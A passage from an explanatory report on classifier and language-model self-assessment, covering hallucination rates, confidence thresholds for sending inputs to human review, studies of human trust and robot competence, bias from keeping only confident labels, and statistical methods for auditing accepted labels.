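The rate excludes correct answers. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its rate is 10/40, or 25%.

The rate varies widely among the leading models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting.

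A low rate doesn't mean that a model has learned more. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 had a rate of 50% and a score of 48 on the firm's net measure, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Together, these figures imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong. Opus answered more questions correctly than Carbon did, but gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Which is preferable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with no answer.

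A model could score a perfect 0% by declining every question. The small model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates on the firm's current list, at 8%, and it surely recalls far fewer facts than the leading models. The rate can also vary for a single model. On the same list, Gemini 4 Carbon has a rate of 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

The rate can also change much faster than knowledge does. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A change that large probably comes mostly from how OpenAI trained the model to respond when it is unsure. How readily a model declines to answer is thus partly the developer's choice, like the confidence cut-off for an ordinary classifier.

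These questions test factual recall, which is a different task from choosing a label. A model that has no record of someone's birthplace can only guess or decline. A model sorting a complaint into "billing" or "delivery" is given the possible answers and can often choose correctly from the wording alone, even if the company and product are new to it. The AA-Omniscience rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra therefore don't establish whether either model would decline to label an input that fits none of its categories.

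## How should a self-assessment be acted on and checked?

A system can act on a self-assessment by accepting the labels it rates highly and sending the other inputs to people. Those people see only the doubtful cases, so someone also has to check the accepted labels for mistakes.

### Choosing a threshold

The usual rule is to accept a label only if its conviction, or some other score, reaches a threshold. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's rule for optimal rejection. A higher threshold usually means fewer mistakes among the accepted labels, but it also means fewer labels are accepted, which leaves more for people to check.

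Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 test inputs and gets 70 wrong. Human review costs $2 per input, reviewers mislabel 3% of inputs, and each wrong label costs $40, whether the classifier or a reviewer made it. A reviewed input therefore costs $3.20 on average.

| Threshold | Labels accepted | Wrong labels accepted | Error rate | Sent to people | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% | 0 | $2,800 |
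| 0.80 | 900 | 30 | 3.3% | 100 | $1,520 |
| 0.90 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 200 | $1,280 |
| 0.95 | 650 | 7 | 1.1% | 350 | $1,400 |
| 0.99 | 400 | 2 | 0.5% | 600 | $2,000 |
| Everything to people | 0 | 0 | – | 1,000 | $3,200 |

The cheapest threshold is 0.90. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, gives a general rule for this choice. Review costs less than acceptance if

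*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*,

where *q* is the probability that the label is right, *r* is the reviewer's error rate, *c* is the cost of a review and *L* is the cost of a mistake. Here the break-even point is 1 − 0.03 − 0.05, or 0.92. Labels with a conviction between 0.90 and 0.95 were right 94% of the time, so the system should accept them. Those between 0.80 and 0.90 were right only 86% of the time, so people should review them. If a mistake cost $10, the break-even point would fall to 0.77, and if it cost $400, it would rise to 0.965.

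Many organisations don't know what a mistake costs. According to *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (Sun et al., 2026), operators usually set the highest error rate they can tolerate and look for the highest acceptance rate within it. A 2% limit would again give a threshold of 0.90. But if staff could review only 100 of the 1,000 inputs, no threshold would satisfy both limits. Under Lonkar's purely theoretical framework, such a system doesn't qualify for automatic use, and the developer may not relax the threshold after seeing the test errors.

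The developer should choose the threshold on one set of labelled data and measure the error rate on another, because the best-looking threshold owes part of its result to chance. Even on fresh data, 16 mistakes in 800 labels would be compatible with a true error rate from about 1.2% to 3.2%.

The confidence score must also apply to the same unit that the system accepts. If an invoice has ten fields and each is right 99% of the time, the whole invoice is right only about 90% of the time, assuming the mistakes are independent.

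A single threshold can work very unevenly across different kinds of input. In *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, a threshold set for a 10% error rate produced 13% in one group of tasks, and the system accepted almost nothing in the others.

An overly cautious threshold sends people cases that the classifier would have labelled correctly. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a system that classifies surface defects in manufactured products. With a threshold of 0.90, it sent 237 of 270 test images to people, although its only two mistakes had confidence below 0.60. All 33 accepted labels were right, but with so few, the 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 89.4% to 100%. A threshold of 0.60 would have sent only 14 images to people and accepted 256 labels without a mistake. But this comparison was made after the results were known and relies on only two errors, so the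 developers would need new data to justify lowering the threshold.

Lonkar points out that raising the threshold doesn't always reduce the error rate. Suppose we add 20 inputs of an unfamiliar kind to the 1,000 in the table, and the classifier mislabels all 20 with confidence above 0.99. Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.99 would increase the error rate from 4.0% to 5.2%, because it removes correct labels and keeps all 20 of these mistakes. A separate limit on distance from the training data might catch these inputs.

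### How people respond

People may ignore a request for help or take over when the classifier would have been right, although the table assumes that they review exactly the inputs the system sends them. Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust*, studied this at HRL Laboratories with two image classifiers that were each 80% accurate. One used its highest output probability as its confidence. The other had a self-assessment module, a second network that received the classifier's internal features and learned to output 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one.

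Each participant labelled 50 photographs with each classifier. The photographs showed ten kinds of object, such as cats, ships and airplanes. For each photograph, the screen showed whether the classifier was requesting help, and the participant had five seconds to decide whether to take over. The participant then saw the classifier's label and confidence, and rated their trust in it.

Sixteen people took part, eight in each of two rounds. In the first round, the classifier requested help whenever its confidence was below a threshold. The threshold started at 50% and moved by five points each time the participant went against the classifier's request. In the second round, a small network decided when to request help, using the classifier's confidence and a prediction of the participant's trust.

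Participants trusted the self-assessing classifier 34% more than the other one in the first round and 52% more in the second. In the first round, the team's accuracy was 95% with the self-assessing classifier and 90% with the other. On average, participants left 2.4 of the self-assessing classifier's mistakes uncorrected, compared with 4.8 of the other's, and took over needlessly 4.1 times, compared with 9.4. An 80% accurate classifier makes ten mistakes on 50 images, so by these figures people labelled about 12 images with the self-assessing classifier and 15 with the other.

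The uncorrected mistakes account for nearly all of the team's errors, so the participants' own labels must have been almost perfect. That is unsurprising for clear photographs of cats and ships, but a person who takes over from a classifier to label an X-ray may also get it wrong. All 16 participants were engineers and scientists at HRL with experience of AI, and they reviewed every label, which people often can't do in practice. The photographs contained only categories the classifier had learned, so the experiment doesn't show whether the module works on unfamiliar inputs. The experiment also didn't include a classifier with recalibrated probabilities, which might have brought some of the same benefit more simply.

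### Robots that ask about their competence

A robot can ask a person whether it is competent in a place, and remember the answer. Burghouts, Huizing and Neerincx (2020), in *Robotic self-assessment of competence*, describe such a system from TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The program takes a network's representation of each camera image and finds the distance, *D*, to the most similar surroundings in the robot's memory. The probability that the robot knows its current surroundings is then

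exp(−*D*²/*S*²).

Burghouts and colleagues set *S* using a large collection of photographs of places, so that a place and its nearest neighbour in the collection get a probability of 0.5 on average. At twice the distance that gives 0.5, the probability is about 0.06. If the probability is too low, the robot asks a person whether it is competent there and stores the answer. Otherwise, it uses the stored answer for the most similar surroundings.

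In the demonstration, the robot had to find people in an office building. In a corridor, where people stand in plain view, it asked a person whether it was competent, and the person said it was. It then applied this answer to other corridors. It asked again in a lab room, where desks and chairs hid people from the camera, and the person said it was not competent there. On a second trip along the same route, it didn't need to ask.

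Burghouts and colleagues also describe a version that starts with written statements, such as "not competent in nature environments". It can apply this statement to a park, because a park looks like a forest and "forest" is close in meaning to "nature".

The evidence for the method is limited. The demonstration used recorded images of one building, with no error rates and no user study, and repeating the same route mostly tests memory. The robot relies on a single stored answer for each place, so one success in a corridor counts as much as a hundred.

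*Factorized Machine Self-Confidence*, Israelsen and colleagues' framework for robots that make decisions, includes past experience as one of five factors. The others are how well the robot has understood the user's intentions, how well its model matches the world, how good its planning method is, and how favourable the expected outcomes are. Past experience could include related tasks and other robots' records. In one example, a delivery vehicle has to avoid a pursuer. If fuel becomes expensive, the pursuer may start to lie in ambush. The vehicle's model leaves out this possibility, but records of earlier deliveries could reveal it.

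Israelsen and colleagues give working calculations for only two factors, planning quality and expected outcomes. They define past experience but do not implement it. This gap is serious because the robot calculates its expected outcomes with its own model of the world, and a wrong model can produce a confident but wrong assessment.

Tests with people cover only the factors that a robot can already calculate. Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (*Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, 2022) recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot past craters, either by steering it or letting it drive itself. Before some tasks, the robot ran 100 simulations and reported its confidence on a five-step scale from "very bad" to "very good". Participants failed significantly less often with these reports than without them, but they also abandoned more tasks.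 Their stated trust rose slightly, but not significantly. The comparison excluded participants who received random reports, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement depended on the reports being accurate.

Israelsen and colleagues also summarise a study in which 255 people decided whether to approve simulated deliveries. Those who saw reports on both planning quality and expected outcomes completed more deliveries on average than the other groups.

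### Keeping only the confident labels

Researchers often apply a classifier to a large dataset and treat its confident labels as facts in a later analysis. *When to Trust Confidence Thresholding* (Kurbucz, 2026) shows how this can make a real effect look smaller.

Suppose a researcher wants to know how much higher members of a group score than non-members, but has only a calibrated probability that each person is a member. The researcher labels everyone whose probability is above a threshold a member and everyone else a non-member. If 80% of the people labelled members and 20% of those labelled non-members belong to the group, the measured difference will be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 times the true one, so a true difference of 10 points will be measured as 6.

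Kurbucz's formula extends this to analyses that control for other variables, such as age. It predicts the estimated effect by multiplying the true effect by a factor, which is the covariance between the label and the probability divided by the variance of the label, after removing whatever the control variables explain from both the label and the probability. A researcher can calculate this factor without knowing anyone's true group. In simulations with a true effect of 1, the factor was 0.25 at a threshold of 0.5 and 0.17 at 0.9, and the average estimates were 0.25 and 0.15. The higher threshold shrank the estimate more because it labelled many real members as non-members.

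Researchers can instead discard everyone whose label is doubtful. In Kurbucz's simulations, a threshold of 0.95 left only 57 of 3,000 cases, and the mean squared error was 456 times that of using the probabilities directly. The corresponding formula is less accurate here. At a threshold of 0.75, it predicts an estimate of about half the true effect, but the average estimate was almost exactly right. At 0.95, it predicts 0.70, but the average was off by 2.6.

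Thresholding does little harm if the classifier is accurate. Kurbucz used records of 30,162 people to estimate the link between high income and years of education. With 2,000 labelled records for training, the estimate from thresholded labels kept about 92% of the effect and was more accurate than the estimate from probabilities. An estimate from the 2,000 labelled records alone was more accurate than either. The theory also assumes that the probabilities are calibrated among people with the same values of the control variables, which is stricter than ordinary calibration.

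In *self-training*, a classifier labels a large unlabelled collection, adds its most confident labels to the training set as if a person had supplied them, and learns again. This can work well, but a confident mistake becomes a training example that reinforces the same mistake in the next round. Kurbucz cites a 2020 study by Arazo and colleagues that documents this "confirmation bias", but Kurbucz tests only a single round of labelling.

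Self-training can also distort measures of experience. Classifier A, from the earlier example, got nine out of ten similar scans right. Suppose it labels another 990 such scans "benign" and its developer adds them to the training data. The next such scan will have 1,000 close neighbours, nearly all labelled "benign", so a program that counts neighbours will register a hundredfold increase in experience. But nobody has checked the new labels, and at A's usual accuracy about 100 of them are wrong. The developer can prevent this false increase by marking machine-made labels and leaving them out of any count of experience.

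### Auditing accepted labels

In the threshold example, reviewers receive 200 inputs, of which the classifier mislabelled 54. They never see the 16 mistakes among the 800 accepted labels. If a new kind of input doubled those mistakes to 32, the reviewers could not tell from the cases they see. People therefore need to check a random sample of the accepted labels as well as the doubtful cases.

Suppose they check 300 accepted labels and find 6 errors, a rate of 2%. A standard 95% interval for the true rate, called the Wilson interval, is

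(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of checks and *z* is 1.96. This gives a range of about 0.9% to 4.3%. Among 100,000 accepted labels, there could be anywhere from 900 to 4,300 mistakes. The audit would satisfy a user who can tolerate 5% but not one who needs less than 3%. Finding 60 errors in 3,000 checks would narrow the range to between 1.6% and 2.6%. If the sample contains no errors, the rule of three gives the upper bound.

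These intervals assume independent checks. Lonkar warns that pages from one bank statement, or invoices from one supplier, are not necessarily independent. If labels for the same supplier's invoices tend to be right or wrong together, 300 labels from ten suppliers are weaker evidence than 300 labels from 300 suppliers.

An audit can include extra doubtful cases if they don't count toward the error estimate. *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills* (2026) describes an audit of 1,220 records that an AI agent had labelled. People checked a random sample of 293 records, plus all 35 with a low-confidence label. They removed 82% of the low-confidence labels, compared with about 4% of labels in the random sample. Pooling the two groups would have overstated the agent's error rate.

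Alternatively, the auditor can divide the labels into confidence bands, check a random sample from each, and weight each band's error rate by its share of the labels. Suppose 90,000 accepted labels have a conviction above 0.99 and 10,000 have less. If the auditor checks 150 from each band and finds 1 error in the upper band and 15 in the lower, the error rate in the combined sample is 5.3%, but the weighted rate is 0.9 × 0.67% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.6%.

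Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this method doesn't require calibrated confidence, because the confidence score only sorts the labels into bands. They tested it on GPT-5.5, which answered 80.5% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points when each band got checks in proportion to its size, and 4.6 points when every band got the same number. A plain random sample of 200 would have a typical error of about 2.8 points, so the bands reduce the error only modestly and can increase it if the auditor divides the checks badly.

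Checking accepted labels can reveal errors, as it did in a large German study. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. AI software marked 262,055 of the examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them all and found 45 cancers among them, about one in every 5,800 examinations. The whole study found 2,881 cancers. The software may have missed more than 45, since the count excludes any cancers that the radiologists also missed.

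Eisemann and colleagues measured reading times only for the group of examinations where at least one radiologist used the software. Radiologists in that group spent an average of 39 seconds on each examination marked normal, so reading all 154,891 of them once would take about 1,680 hours. These examinations contained 20 of the 45 cancers. Reading a random sample of 10,000 would take only 108 hours, but the sample would probably contain just one or two cancers. Sampling can therefore measure how often the software is wrong, but it misses most of the individual mistakes.

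### Getting more from a few labels

Unlabelled data can make a small audit more precise. *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* presents an early method for two-class classifiers. It assumes that the scores are a mixture of two standard distributions, one for each class. The unlabelled scores determine most of the shape of the mixture, and a few labelled examples help show which part belongs to which class. The fitted curves then give the classifier's error rates at any threshold.

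With as few as 10 labels, this method accurately estimated the performance of a pedestrian detector. Its estimates were biased for one classifier of handwritten digits, whose scores didn't follow the assumed distributions. The researchers had also used fully labelled data to find out which distributions fit well, which a new user could not do. Ten labels are also too few to reveal rare mistakes. If 2% of the classifier's labels are wrong, a random sample of 10 will contain no errors 82% of the time.

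Choi and colleagues examined another approach, in which a second language model judges all of the first model's answers. People check a sample to find how often the judge accepts right answers, *s*, and wrong ones, *a*. If the judge accepts a share *q* of all the answers, the estimated accuracy is

(*q* − *a*)/(*s* − *a*).

If a judge accepts 95% of a model's right answers, 40% of its wrong ones and 84% overall, the model's estimated accuracy is 80%. In the tests, estimating accuracy this way would have needed fewer human labels than a plain random audit for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on text questions and for none on questions with images, even assuming ideal conditions for the judge. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but a judge that accepted every answer would have been right about 80.5% of the time.

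*Prediction-powered inference* uses predictions to correct for luck in the audit sample. Zou, Witten and Williamson (2026), in *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation*, extend it to measures such as the true positive rate and AUROC. For an error rate, the estimate is

observed rate in the sample + *w* × (predicted rate overall − predicted rate in the sample).

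Suppose the audit finds a 2.0% error rate in 300 labels. A model trained to predict mistakes gives a rate of 2.5% for those labels and 3.0% for all 100,000, which suggests that the sample happened to be slightly easier than the rest. If the weight *w* is 0.8, the corrected estimate is 2.0% + 0.8 × (3.0% − 2.5%) = 2.4%.

The auditor calculates *w* from the checked labels by dividing the covariance between predicted and actual errors by the variance of the predictions. If the predictions are useless, *w* is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the ordinary audit result. Zou and colleagues prove that with enough labels the method is at least as precise as using the labels alone, even if the predictions are poor. With few labels, *w* is uncertain and the guarantee may not hold.

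The method requires that the auditor check a random sample of the labels and that the prediction model be trained on other data. Zou and colleagues also give versions for covariate shift. They tested the method on simulated data and applied it to wine-quality data.

The method helps more when the predictions correlate strongly with the real errors. With plentiful unlabelled data, a correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance of the estimate by about half, roughly as much as doubling the number of human checks would. A correlation of 0.3 cuts it by only 9%. Predictions based on the classifier's own confidence will probably correlate weakly with its confident mistakes, so an audit of accepted labels may still need almost as many human checks as it would without the method.
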